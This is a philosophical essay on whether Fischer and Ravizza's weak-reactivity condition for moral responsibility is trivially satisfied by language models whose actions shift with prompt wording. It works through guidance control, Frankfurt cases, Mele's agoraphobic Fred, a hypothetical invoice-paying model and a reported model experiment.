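# Is Weak Reactivity to Reasons Trivially Satisfied by Prompt-Sensitive Language Models?

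## What weak reactivity is and how a language model answers a prompt

Weak reactivity to reasons is a condition on moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Roughly, the process behind a person's action meets the condition if, in at least one possible situation, it would have led the person to act differently because there was good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza had human beings in mind, but the condition also raises a question about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and software agents. These programs take in text and produce text in reply. Their replies change when the request changes, sometimes even slightly, so they may seem to meet the condition regardless of how they handle reasons.

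In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model to check incoming invoices and gives it access to the payment system. An invoice for $4,800 arrives from a regular supplier, the amount matches the order, and the goods are in the warehouse. A clerk types, "Please check this invoice and pay it if everything is in order." The model pays. The clerk then opens a test copy of the system, in which no payment has gone out, and gives the model the same invoice with the words, "Check this invoice, please, and if everything is in order, pay it." This time the model refuses, although nothing about the invoice, the supplier or the goods has changed.

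Most people would take the refusal as a sign that the model tracks reasons poorly. But weak reactivity requires only one scenario in which a good reason to act otherwise exists and the agent acts on it, so an agent can be weakly reactive even if its behavior also changes when nothing relevant has changed. A model that refuses this easily will presumably also refuse in some scenario where a fraudster has altered the supplier's bank details, and one such refusal may seem to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition.

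*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), a paper on free will in language models, describes reason-responsiveness as a system's ability to adjust its behavior when it encounters new information or reasons for action. This description makes the invoice model's pass look even easier, because the model adjusts its behavior all the time. By contrast, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that such systems bear moral judgment or responsibility, even where they help people decide. Neither position settles whether a model is weakly reactive, because Fischer and Ravizza's condition requires more than adjusting behavior.

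### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza call the control that moral responsibility requires "guidance control." As Todd and Tognazzini put it in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), an agent exercises guidance control over an action if and only if the action "issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism." Nearly all the terms in this definition are technical.

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cars to distinguish guidance control from the more familiar regulative control. In an ordinary car, a driver who turns right could have turned left instead, and this power to go either way is regulative control. The second car has a hidden fault that would make it veer right if the driver tried to steer anywhere else. The driver never tries. He steers right as he would in a sound car, and the fault plays no part in what happens. He lacks regulative control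 because he could not have made the car go left. He still has guidance control because he is steering the car, which he would not be doing if a sneeze or a seizure had jerked the wheel.

A critic can reply that this driver still had some alternatives, since he could at least have tried to turn left. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiments aim to remove even those alternatives. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in, and Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Jones seems responsible for the killing although he could not have done otherwise. Fischer concludes that guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires, and his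 theory with Ravizza adopts this conclusion. Philosophers still argue about whether such examples work, and the encyclopedia's entry reports no clear winner.

It also creates a difficulty for them, because it is unclear in what sense Jones responded to reasons if he could not have done otherwise. They answer by looking only at the mechanism, the process that actually produced the action. Fischer says he means little more than "way" by "mechanism", not a component inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would ordinarily be glad to switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked. Unknown to Zappa, a demonic Jerry Garcia stands ready to make him continue if he shows any inclination to stop. With Garcia in place, Zappa would keep playing the banjo whatever Hendrix asked. But Garcia has not intervened. Zappa's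 ordinary deliberation produced the banjo playing, and without Garcia there, that deliberation would respond to Hendrix's request. So the test holds the kind of process fixed and lets the circumstances vary.

The theory is weak on how to tell whether a process in another scenario is of the same kind. Fischer offers no general rule and assumes that people have reliable intuitions about clear cases, such as ordinary deliberation versus electronic stimulation of the brain.

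The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Secret brain stimulation or hypnosis could install a process that responds very well to reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza do not want the victim to count as responsible for the results. On their account, people come to own their mechanisms as they grow up, by acquiring certain beliefs about themselves. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) requires the agent to see that his choices have effects in the world, to accept that he is a fair target for reactions such as resentment, and to base this view of himself on the evidence in an appropriate way. He adds that he would consider dropping the second requirement. It is hard to say whether a language model could own a mechanism in this sense, but weak reactivity does not require ownership.

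### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

The remaining term in the definition is "moderately reasons-responsive". The theory divides responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognized reasons into choice and action. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, a dancer who hears that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her. Matilda is receptive, since she recognizes that she ought to stop waltzing, but she is having too much fun and on this occasion does not react.

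Fischer and Ravizza require more of receptivity than of reactivity. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive when it is regularly receptive and at least weakly reactive. Regular receptivity requires a range of scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise. These scenarios must form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider. Someone doesn't meet this requirement if they recognize that one price is too high for a concert ticket but cannot recognize that a higher price is also too high. Some of the reasons the agent recognizes must be moral.

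For weak reactivity one scenario is enough. Todd and Tognazzini set the condition out in four clauses. A mechanism is weakly reactive exactly when at least one possible scenario fits this description:

1. A sufficient reason exists for doing otherwise.
2. The mechanism at work is of the same kind as in the actual case.
3. The agent recognizes that reason.
4. Because of it, the agent chooses to do otherwise and does so.

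"Otherwise" means differently from how the agent actually acted. A sufficient reason is one strong enough to justify the different action, and in this half of the theory it need not be a moral reason. All four clauses have to hold in the same scenario. Fischer and Ravizza required only one such scenario because they believed that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to every reason.

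Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give the example of Marcia, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport. She is depressed, though not incapacitated, and stays on the couch even though she knows she ought to go. To test her reactivity, Coates and Swenson hold fixed the mechanism that kept her at home, her depressed deliberation, and change the incentives. She would plausibly leave if a credible caller offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour, or if she smelled smoke and realized that the building was on fire. In each scenario, the same mechanism is operating, and she has a sufficient reason to leave, recognizes it, and leaves because of it. Her mechanism is therefore weakly reactive, even though it did not move her to keep her promise. Coates and Swenson call the bar for weak reactivity "especially low".

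The same procedure applies to the invoice model. It actually paid, so doing otherwise means refusing. The model refused when the request was reworded, but a different word order is no reason to withhold money from a supplier, so that scenario fails the first clause and doesn't show that the model is weakly reactive. Now suppose that the clerk keeps the original wording, but the bank account on the invoice doesn't match the one on file, which is a sufficient reason to refuse. If the model refuses, the remaining questions are whether the same kind of mechanism was operating, whether the model recognized the mismatch, and whether it refused because of the mismatch. Finally, suppose that the invoice has the mismatched account and the request has the new word order. An observer can learn very little from a refusal in this case, because the new word order was enough to produce one when the account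 was correct. The fourth clause may still be false, even though there is a sufficient reason to refuse and the model does refuse.

Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, word the condition differently. They paraphrase Fischer and Ravizza as saying that a weakly reactive mechanism must already be regularly receptive, and that the scenario in which the agent acts must be one of those that make up the understandable pattern. The difference matters little for humans, because moderate reasons-responsiveness requires both regular receptivity and weak reactivity anyway. But it could decide whether a language model counts as weakly reactive. On this wording, a model whose recognition of reasons forms no understandable pattern is not weakly reactive, however well it does in one scenario. The charge that the condition is trivial is therefore most likely to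 succeed against the four-clause version, which considers reactivity on its own.

Weak reactivity is easy to confuse with weak reasons-responsiveness, an older idea of Fischer's that applied to the whole mechanism, including its recognition of reasons. According to the supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people could meet that older condition even if their sensitivity to reasons was very limited or even insane, and this was one of the problems that the 1998 book was meant to fix. Weak reactivity is only one half of the revised condition.

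### What the other scenarios are for

This seems like a bit of a trick, because Fischer and Ravizza say that a responsible agent need not have been able to do otherwise, and then define the agent's control by what happens in scenarios where the agent does otherwise.

The reply is that other scenarios help to describe the actual process. A wine glass is fragile even if it spends its whole existence in a padded box. People explain its fragility by saying that it would shatter if it fell, but its present structure is what makes it fragile. Fischer likewise treats reasons-responsiveness as a dispositional property of the sequence of events that actually led to the action. He writes that facts about other possible worlds matter only because they help to specify properties of this kind, and that they do not show that the agent had genuine access to those worlds. Cyr and Tognazzini separate the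 direction of reasoning from the direction of explanation. The fact that a mechanism would respond in another scenario is a reason to believe that it is responsive, but does not make it responsive.

They also point out that the possibility of doing something does not amount to the ability to do it. A bad golfer whose ball lands in a bunker might have hit a hole-in-one, in the sense that nothing ruled it out, but he still lacks the ability to hit one. Fischer similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to act differently from the mere possibility that something different happens, perhaps by accident or through a random process. He was arguing with philosophers who base responsibility on having alternatives, but the distinction is also relevant to language models because their answers usually involve a random step.

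When an experiment gives a model several versions of the same request, each run is evidence about the process behind the original answer, and its worth depends on what caused the answers to differ. If the model refuses because it notices the wrong bank account, the run reveals a capacity that the model may have had all along, even when it paid. If it refuses because the word order was shuffled, the run also reveals a disposition, but not the kind Fischer and Ravizza were looking for.

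### Responsible and blameworthy

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish being responsible for an action from being blameworthy for it. Their working hypothesis, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, is that someone is responsible for an action if they are an apt target for attitudes such as gratitude or resentment because of it. Blame requires more than this and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, may follow when someone is judged responsible for behavior that is wrong or bad. A person can also be responsible for something morally neutral, like choosing the blue cup, without deserving praise or blame. So even if nobody should blame a computer program for paying an invoice, that doesn't settle whether the program is responsible for paying it.

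In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) use this distinction to answer an objection from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Mele's character Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, because he fears fire more than the outdoors. That one scenario is enough to make him weakly reactive, and Mele doubts that a man in Fred's condition is responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza accept that their theory counts him as responsible. They think he differs in an important way from someone with an irresistible urge, or someone whose brain is under another person's control. But they would not blame him, and they suggest that a theory of blameworthiness should take into account facts such as that only a raging fire could move him.

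Some readers will find this too convenient, since it lets defenders of the theory call Fred responsible while agreeing with nearly everything Mele wants to say about him. But it clarifies what weak reactivity would imply for a language model. A model could be weakly reactive without being blameworthy for anything. It might not even be responsible, because it could lack regular receptivity, fail to own its mechanism, or fail the separate requirement of knowing enough about what it is doing. Discomfort with blaming a program therefore doesn't show that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy. To show that, one would have to apply the condition itself to how these programs work.

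### From prompt to action

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training sets the numbers inside the function, often many billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one request to the next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

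The prompt is the text that the model starts from, and it usually has more than one author. Whoever sets the model up for a job writes the system prompt, and in the invoice case they might tell the model to pay only when an invoice matches an order. The user prompt is the request itself, here the clerk's sentence. The model receives both, along with the text of the invoice, in one long sequence. The clerk's choice of words and the supplier's bank account are both part of this input, so either can shift the probabilities, by an amount that depends on training.

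Sampling is the step that picks the token. The program usually draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20 percent comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At zero, the program takes the most likely token every time.

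The clerk could therefore get different answers for two reasons. The new wording may have changed the probabilities, which is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Or the probabilities may have stayed much the same and the model happened to sample a different answer, as it could have if the clerk had repeated the first request word for word. The clerk can't tell which happened from one payment and one refusal, and would have to run each wording many times and compare how often the model refuses.

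Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. That text joins the sequence, so whatever the model has written about the invoice becomes input for the tokens that follow. A sentence noting that the account number does not match may suggest that the model has recognized the reason, but it is weaker evidence that the mismatch caused the refusal.

Fischer and Ravizza's condition concerns what an agent does, and it is not obvious what counts as doing something for a function that produces text. The clearest candidate is a tool call, a piece of text in a set format that other software carries out. When the invoice model produces a call to the payment system with an amount and an account number, the system transfers the money. A refusal is another candidate. Fischer and Ravizza mean their account to cover omissions, such as Marcia's failure to drive to the airport, as well as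 actions, so a model that declines to pay can at least fit the form of the theory. A third candidate is a verdict that somebody relies on, such as "approve" or "reject" in a system where a clerk makes the payment.

Calling these actions in a thin sense does not concede that the model intends anything. The fourth clause says that the agent *chooses* and does otherwise, and anyone who agrees with the title of *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* will object to the word "chooses" before even considering the argument about reasons. The thin sense is still enough to state the triviality argument fairly, since that argument starts from changes in what models do. It also rules out many irrelevant changes. If a model writes "Payment sent" after one prompt and "I have paid the invoice" after another, but sends the same call to the payment system both times, it has produced different text but has not done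 otherwise.

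## Why one scenario was thought to be enough

Fischer chose a condition that a single scenario can satisfy because the more demanding one he considered would have excused nearly everyone who does wrong on purpose. A condition this weak seems open to the objection that it is trivial.

The earliest version of Fischer's theory is in a 1987 essay, published in Polish as *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna* (2021). Fischer began with clear cases. In one, a hypnotist has given a man the urge to punch whoever is near him when the telephone rings. The man does so, and would have done so however strong his reasons for holding back. In another, someone thinks it over and gives five percent of her salary to the charity United Way, but she would presumably keep the money if she found out that the charity had committed fraud. Fischer proposed that responsibility depends on this difference.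 He then had to decide how closely a person's actions must follow the reasons.

### The strong condition and the people it would excuse

The strictest answer is strong reasons-responsiveness. The mechanism that produced an action is strongly reasons-responsive if, had it operated when there was a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would have recognized the reason, chosen to do otherwise, and done so. An agent can fail at any of these steps. Fischer suggests that some psychopaths with delusions don't recognize the reasons they have, and that some people with compulsions or phobias recognize them but don't choose accordingly. Others choose accordingly but can't carry out the choice.

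Fischer accepts that acting from a strongly responsive mechanism is enough for responsibility, but denies that it is necessary. His clearest example is a thief who takes a book from a shop, knowing that this is wrong and that he will be caught. In the actual situation, the thief has a sufficient reason not to steal, recognizes it, and steals anyway, so his mechanism is not strongly reasons-responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for the theft. Neither would anyone else who knowingly does wrong, at least when the wrongness of the act is a sufficient reason to avoid it. Their failure to act on a reason they recognize would excuse them, even though it seems to be what makes them blameworthy.

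It would also give odd results for people who do nothing wrong. Fischer imagines going to a basketball game, with good reason to go. If he had had a sufficient reason to stay home, it would have been a deadline for an important manuscript, and he would have gone anyway out of weakness of will. He also imagines spending an afternoon working for United Way, which he would have done even if he had faced the deadline. He seems responsible for both acts and seems to deserve praise for the charity work. Weakness of will in circumstances that never arose shouldn't change that.

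Fischer instead adopted a weaker condition, which depends on different scenarios. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and philosophers compare worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Strong reasons-responsiveness depends on the closest worlds in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise. In Fischer's basketball example, those are worlds with the deadline, and in them he still goes to the game. Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only that the agent act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in some world with the actual laws of nature, however remote. In one such world the ticket costs $1,000 and Fischer stays home. In another, he would lose his permanent job if he spent an afternoon at United Way, so he doesn't volunteer. The book thief would presumably leave the book on the shelf for some incentive. The weak condition therefore allows the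 agent to be responsible in all these cases.

Fischer meant this condition to exclude people whom no reason could move, such as a thief who would take the book even knowing that the theft would cause his own death and his family's. He thinks the mechanism behind such a theft rules out responsibility. Considering remote possible worlds was supposed to distinguish these people from those who ignore a good reason but could be moved by some other reason.

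### Strange patterns

The weak condition also admitted some people whom Fischer wanted to exclude. Ferdinand Schoeman, a philosopher who edited the volume in which the essay appeared, described a man who kills many people with a saber on the Staten Island Ferry. The man would have held back only if he had known that it was Friday and therefore a holiday. Because he responds in that one scenario, he seems to satisfy the weak condition, though he hardly seems sane enough to be responsible. In a footnote, Fischer conceded that the example was a problem for his theory. He saw two possible replies. He could say that a different mechanism would be at work on the Friday, or he could restrict the reasons that count.

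In *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, a master's thesis on Fischer and Ravizza's early joint work, Whiteley (1992) argued that responding to "some possible reason" is too weak to be sufficient for responsibility, but that restricting which reasons count could repair the condition. Fischer also had doubts. The philosopher Michael McKenna notes that Fischer presented weak reasons-responsiveness in his 1994 book only as a "first approximation" to a full account.

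Fischer and Ravizza saw that requiring more scenarios would not solve the problem. McKenna illustrates why with a woman named Edwina, who helps a man named Edward and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees hat. Suppose she would also have refused in two other scenarios, one in which he had just been singing a Beatles song and one in which he smelled of garlic. She would then respond in three scenarios instead of one, but her behavior would make no more sense.

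The ferry killer and Edwina lack a sensible grasp of which considerations matter and how much. So Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the third chapter of their 1998 book, reject both the strong condition and the weak one, and require more of an agent's recognition of reasons than of the agent's reaction to them. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests their theory against research on autism, explains the recognition requirement with an imaginary interview. A third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations. The answers must form a pattern that the interviewer can understand, given the agent's own values and beliefs, and that is at least minimally grounded in reality. Among other things, the interviewer wants to know whether the agent "sees why one reason is stronger than another".

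The ferry killer would presumably fail this interview, because he could not explain why the day of the week counts for more than the passengers' lives. The book thief would pass, because he knows why he should not steal. He fails to act on those reasons, but the new theory requires no more reactivity than the old one. It therefore implies that the thief is responsible and the killer is not, a pair of verdicts that neither of the earlier conditions could deliver.

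But the solution works only if the killer is strange in what he recognizes. Imagine a second killer who gives excellent answers. He agrees that the passengers' lives matter far more than the calendar, and he can say why. Suppose his religion also forbids violence on the holiday, that this gives him a sufficient reason to hold back that day, and that no other reason would ever stop him. He is regularly receptive and weakly reactive, so on the 1998 theory he has the responsiveness that responsibility requires. This isn't absurd, since a murderer who understands what he is doing and still keeps the holiday seems to have some control over himself, and many people would blame him without hesitation. But they would be assuming that because he can stop himself on the holiday, he can also stop himself on other days. Fischer and Ravizza make the same assumption about everyone.

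The wording of the condition also became stricter over these years. The 1987 essay requires only that in some possible world there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the actual mechanism operates, and the agent does otherwise. Read literally, this would cover a man who never notices that his ticket costs $1,000 and stays home on a whim. Fischer can't have wanted that, since he describes the agent throughout as responding to reasons. According to *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, the 1998 book's definition of weak reasons-responsiveness also requires the agent to recognize the reason. Weak reactivity, as Todd and Tognazzini define it, further requires that the agent do otherwise *for* that reason. A language model that rejects a faulty invoice only because of a change in word order satisfies the 1987 wording but fails this last requirement.

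### One reaction as proof of a general power

Fischer and Ravizza put their assumption in a phrase: reactivity is "all of a piece." If a mechanism can react to any reason to do otherwise, then, as Todd and Tognazzini quote them, "it can react to all such reasons." The argument for needing only one scenario goes like this:

1. In at least one scenario, the mechanism operates and the agent does otherwise for a sufficient reason.
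2. A mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to all of them.
3. So the mechanism that actually operated could have reacted to the reason that the agent actually had.

Fischer and Ravizza use the single scenario as evidence about what an agent could have done with the reason he actually had. The book thief might put the book back if someone offered him a fortune, but he is blamed for what he did without the offer. In a passage from their 1998 book, quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, they say that an understandable pattern of recognition makes it plausible that the mechanism has the "cognitive power" to recognize the actual incentive to do otherwise. Some reactivity, in at least one scenario, makes it plausible that the mechanism also has the "executive power" to react to that incentive. On this view, one scenario is enough to demonstrate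 the power, much as starting a car once shows that its battery isn't dead.

Testing reactivity with one scenario is reasonable for many people. Marcia, who stayed on the couch instead of collecting her friend from the airport, would have left the house for a million dollars. Her depression therefore hasn't destroyed her ability to get up and go when she decides to, so it is natural to conclude that she could have gone to the airport. Recognition might need a longer test because recognizing reasons takes knowledge that varies by topic, and someone may be shrewd about money but hopeless about other people's feelings. Turning a decision into action seems to require much the same ability each time.

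The inference has two weak points. One is that a mechanism may react to a very strong reason without being able to react to weaker ones, just as a stiff door that opens when two people throw themselves against it may not open for a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism, a mechanism that reacts only to a few very strong reasons seems to have a general capacity to react to strong reasons, but not to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a very strong reason sometimes brings a different mechanism into operation, as they say about a drug user named Brown, but a critic will want to know how to tell when that has happened.

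The other weak point is the kind of reason. A woman who is terrified of flying might change her diet when her doctor tells her to and her investments when the market turns, but not board the plane to her brother's funeral, although she is sure that she should. She seems to react to some kinds of reasons but not others. Todd and Tognazzini point out that the theory rules this out, because it allows local deficiencies in recognizing reasons but not in reacting to them. Fischer and Ravizza would have to say that she can board the plane but finds it very hard. That may be true, but her change of diet is little evidence for it. Good evidence would be that she had once boarded a plane for a similar reason.

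Many critics have attacked the claim, and Todd and Tognazzini list Derk Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson among them. It holds up fairly well as a rule of thumb about ordinary adults, because someone who can act on a wide range of reasons can usually act on one more. But it goes far beyond the evidence when applied to every possible mechanism, and we would expect it to fail in cases like phobias. Weak reactivity needs this general principle, because without it a reaction in one remote scenario is little evidence that the agent could have acted on the reason they actually ignored.

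### Ignoring a reason in a determined world

Fischer and Ravizza have a strong motive for not requiring that the agent would have reacted to the reason she actually had. That test is simpler than looking at fortunes and fires, and it might seem to avoid these problems, but they want their theory to be compatible with causal determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement, they acknowledge that if reactivity were not a general capacity, it would be harder to reconcile a reasons-responsive theory with the claim that determined agents can be responsible.

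McKenna and another philosopher, Paul Russell, turned this into an objection. The book thief is blameworthy because he saw that stealing was wrong and stole anyway. If determinism is true, he steals again in the nearest possible world where he has that same reason not to, because nothing relevant has changed. Evidence that he is reactive therefore has to come from a world where he has some other reason, such as an offer of $10,000 to put the book back. So according to the theory, he is blameworthy for ignoring one reason, and his reaction to a different reason shows that he had control. The encyclopedia's supplement calls this an irony and leaves open whether it is a good ground for rejecting the theory.

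Whether one scenario is enough depends largely on the "all of a piece" claim. If the claim is true, the thief's response to the $10,000 shows that he could also have responded to the wrongness of stealing. If it is false, his response shows only that he can respond to money, while what he is blamed for is ignoring the wrongness of stealing.

Determinism is less of a problem for weak reactivity than the objection may suggest. It implies that the thief would steal again if the whole past and all the laws were the same, but not that he would steal in every world in which he knows that stealing is wrong. In some of those worlds he slept better or grew up with different friends, and in one of them he may put the book back because taking it would be wrong. Weak reactivity isn't limited to the nearest world, so its defenders may appeal to worlds like these. In the notes to a 2005 paper, McKenna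 credits the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji with suggesting that one could keep the reason fixed and change the agent's background beliefs, and he adds that this is very similar to a point of his own.

This seems a good solution, and a determinist could use it. But it changes the test by requiring at least one scenario in which the thief reacts to the actual reason, whereas weak reactivity requires only that he react to some sufficient reason. Someone who responds only to bribes could pass the original test but fail the revised one.

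### Fred and the fire

Mele's example of Fred, an agoraphobe who missed his daughter's wedding, shows the same gap without appealing to determinism. Fred's family had often tried to persuade him to leave the house and had offered him many incentives, but nothing worked. He would have left if the house had been on fire. Mele describes a possible world with the same laws of nature in which the fire happens on the day of the wedding, and Fred flees the house and then attends the wedding.

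Fred's case meets all four clauses of weak reactivity. The fire is a sufficient reason to leave. Mele intends the mechanism operating during the fire to be the one that kept Fred at home, and Fischer and Ravizza don't dispute this. Fred recognizes that the fire is a reason to go, and he goes because of it, by what Mele considers the right sort of causal sequence. Fred also seems regularly receptive to reasons, since he can understand that a father ought to be at his daughter's wedding. Mele still doubts that Fred is responsible for missing it, because Fred isn't responsible for becoming agoraphobic and the fear is so debilitating that only something as frightening as a fire could get him to decide to leave.

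Fischer and Ravizza quote Mele's more general point that even in extreme cases of phobia or addiction, one can usually imagine some reason that would have moved the person. If so, Fred's case isn't unusual, and a condition that requires only one effective reason in some possible world will be satisfied by nearly everybody, including many people whose illness seems to excuse them. The objection that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy was therefore made about human beings long before it was made about chatbots.

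In their 2000 reply, Fischer and Ravizza assume, in Fred's favor, that he isn't to blame for his phobia. If he were, they would trace his responsibility for staying home to whatever he did to cause the phobia, as one does with a drunk driver who chose to drink. Given the assumption, his responsibility depends on whether his urge to stay inside is irresistible. They say it is strong but resistible, since the fire would overcome it, so they hold him responsible, though they would not blame him.

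The fire shows that Fred can resist the urge to stay inside when his house is burning, but Mele questions whether he can resist it for a wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply in a footnote that because reactivity is all of a piece, Fred's mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had. Their position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who shares Mele's doubt. Fred's case is one of the best available reasons for thinking that reactivity is *not* all of a piece, so a defender can't show that he is able to attend the wedding by assuming that it is. The independent evidence, ten years of failed persuasion and failed incentives, suggests that he isn't able to. The fire may not even be a case in which good judgment overcomes fear, since Fred may leave only because he fears the fire more than he fears going outside.

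The reply is more convincing where it contrasts Fred with a victim of brain manipulation, who is "like a marionette." Fred's own deliberation keeps him at home, and is at least somewhat sensitive to what is going on around him. But we can recognize this difference without calling Fred responsible, for instance by saying that he has a little control while the victim has none. Coates and Swenson later moved in this direction by extending the account to degrees of responsibility.

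### Spheres of responsiveness

By 2006 Fischer had become more flexible. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, he describes his general method as finding natural principles that capture the clear cases and accepting that they may have jarring consequences elsewhere. He still doesn't think Fred's case counts decisively against the theory, because moral responsibility is "messy around the edges." But he also says he and Ravizza could accept Mele's proposal to "beef up" the reactivity condition until people as ill as Fred no longer satisfy it.

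The stronger condition would use what Fischer calls "spheres of responsiveness". A reaction in one of the outer spheres might not show enough responsiveness for moral responsibility. Fischer leaves the question of where the boundary lies for another occasion, and he admits that it may be hard to state exactly how strong an urge must be to excuse someone. He cares more that the main parts of the theory would survive the change, above all the claim that responsibility is compatible with determinism. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) is one of several later works that take up Mele's challenge to the condition.

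In a footnote, Fischer writes that the spheres are consistent with the claim about reactivity, because even someone with the power to react to every reason may find it very hard to use that power on a given occasion. Todd and Tognazzini read him as going further, citing the same paper for the view that the theory's fundamentals can survive without the claim. One scenario is no longer enough, whether or not the claim is true. If it is false, the fire doesn't show that Fred could have gone to the wedding. If it is true, he could have gone, but the difficulty of going may still excuse him, and a single reaction to a fire doesn't show how difficult going would have been.

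The idea of spheres helps show how Fred differs from a model that changes its answer too easily. The scenario in which Fred leaves his house is remote, but he leaves because of a fire, which is an excellent reason to leave. In nearby scenarios, in which his relatives plead with him or offer him something nice, he stays.

A language model is erratic, in the sense used here, if it changes its action about as often for irrelevant changes of prompt as for relevant ones. Such a model can change its action without anything like a fire. It might well refuse to pay when the clerk rewords the request, even though the rewording gives it no reason to refuse. It is hard to think of a scenario closer to the actual one.

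Counting only the inner spheres would therefore exclude Fred but do much less to exclude the erratic model. Some nearby scenarios contain an invoice with the wrong bank account, and the model will probably refuse in some of these. Whether it refuses because of the account falls under the fourth clause and can't be determined from the scenario's distance.

The 1987 essay's comparison with knowledge shows what the condition leaves out. Fischer borrows a theory from Robert Nozick and others on which a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, which means that she would not hold the belief if it were false and would hold it in a variety of circumstances in which it was true. Fischer's example is someone who sees a banana on a supermarket shelf. If she knows that it is there, she would not think so if the shelf were empty, and presumably she would still think so if the lights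 were a little dimmer. Fischer points out that responsibility requires a looser connection than knowledge does, since the scenarios relevant to responsibility can be more remote.

He is comparing how a belief changes when the facts change with how an action changes when the reasons change. Knowledge also requires the belief to stay the same when the facts do, but weak reactivity does not require an agent to keep acting the same way when the reasons stay the same. Fred, who has not left his house in ten years, would easily meet such a requirement, while an erratic model would fail it.

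## The argument that prompt sensitivity makes the condition empty

Leaving out steadiness costs Fischer and Ravizza little where human beings are concerned, since few people refuse to pay a bill because someone has reworded the request. Language models sometimes do, and a critic can turn the omission into an argument:

1. One scenario is enough for weak reactivity.
2. A prompt-sensitive language model changes its action after almost any kind of change to its prompt, relevant or irrelevant.
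3. So at least one prompt that contains a sufficient reason to do otherwise will lead the model to do otherwise.
4. So every prompt-sensitive model is weakly reactive.
5. If a model meets a condition regardless of how it treats reasons, the condition does no work in deciding whether the model is responsible.
6. So weak reactivity does no work for prompt-sensitive models.

The invoice model actually paid, but a clerk could have worded the request in countless other ways, so the number of possible prompts with a wrong bank account is enormous. Suppose that the model ignores bank accounts completely, but that accidents of wording lead it to refuse one request in ten. If these accidents are independent of one another, the chance that it pays all of fifty invoices with a wrong account is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent, so it will almost certainly refuse at least one. A refusal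 isn't logically guaranteed, because a very strange model could be thrown off by word order on good invoices and still pay every bad one.

The argument also needs much less sensitivity than its second premise suggests. Researchers can measure how often a model changes its action when only the wording changes, but a low rate wouldn't help Fischer and Ravizza much. A model that changes its action once in ten thousand rewordings still provides the one scenario that weak reactivity requires.

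The argument makes a suspicious inference from "the model does otherwise when there is a sufficient reason" to "the model is weakly reactive." Weak reactivity also requires the agent to recognize the reason and act because of it, and neither requirement appears in the argument. The critic can reply that observers see only what the model does, not why, so they will credit it with responding to reasons whenever its action changes at the right moment, and these requirements will make no practical difference. This reply has some force, because people do reason in roughly this way.

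### Inferring responsiveness from a changed answer

*Moral Agency in Silico* reports an experiment with four models, all since replaced: ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus. Each had to decide whether a self-driving car should carry on and kill two pedestrians or veer off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four chose to kill the passenger, but they switched to killing the pedestrians when the prompt said the passenger was the model's mother. The experiment then added pedestrians until the model went back to sacrificing the passenger. This took 3 pedestrians for o1-preview, 5 for Claude Opus, 8 for ChatGPT-4 and 20 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With friends watching and pleading, the numbers rose to 5, 30, 10 and 500 respectively.

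More deaths are a reason to choose differently, and all the models eventually did. But the paper's hypothesis would have failed only if the decisions had remained "static and unaltered," so an erratic model could easily pass the test, for example by switching whenever the prompt listed the two options in reverse order. The paper does say that consistent adjustment would support the hypothesis, but the changes it describes all concern things that might matter, such as deaths, family and the opinions of friends. Without an irrelevant change for comparison, such as a different car color, it is hard to tell how much of the switching was due to the deaths.

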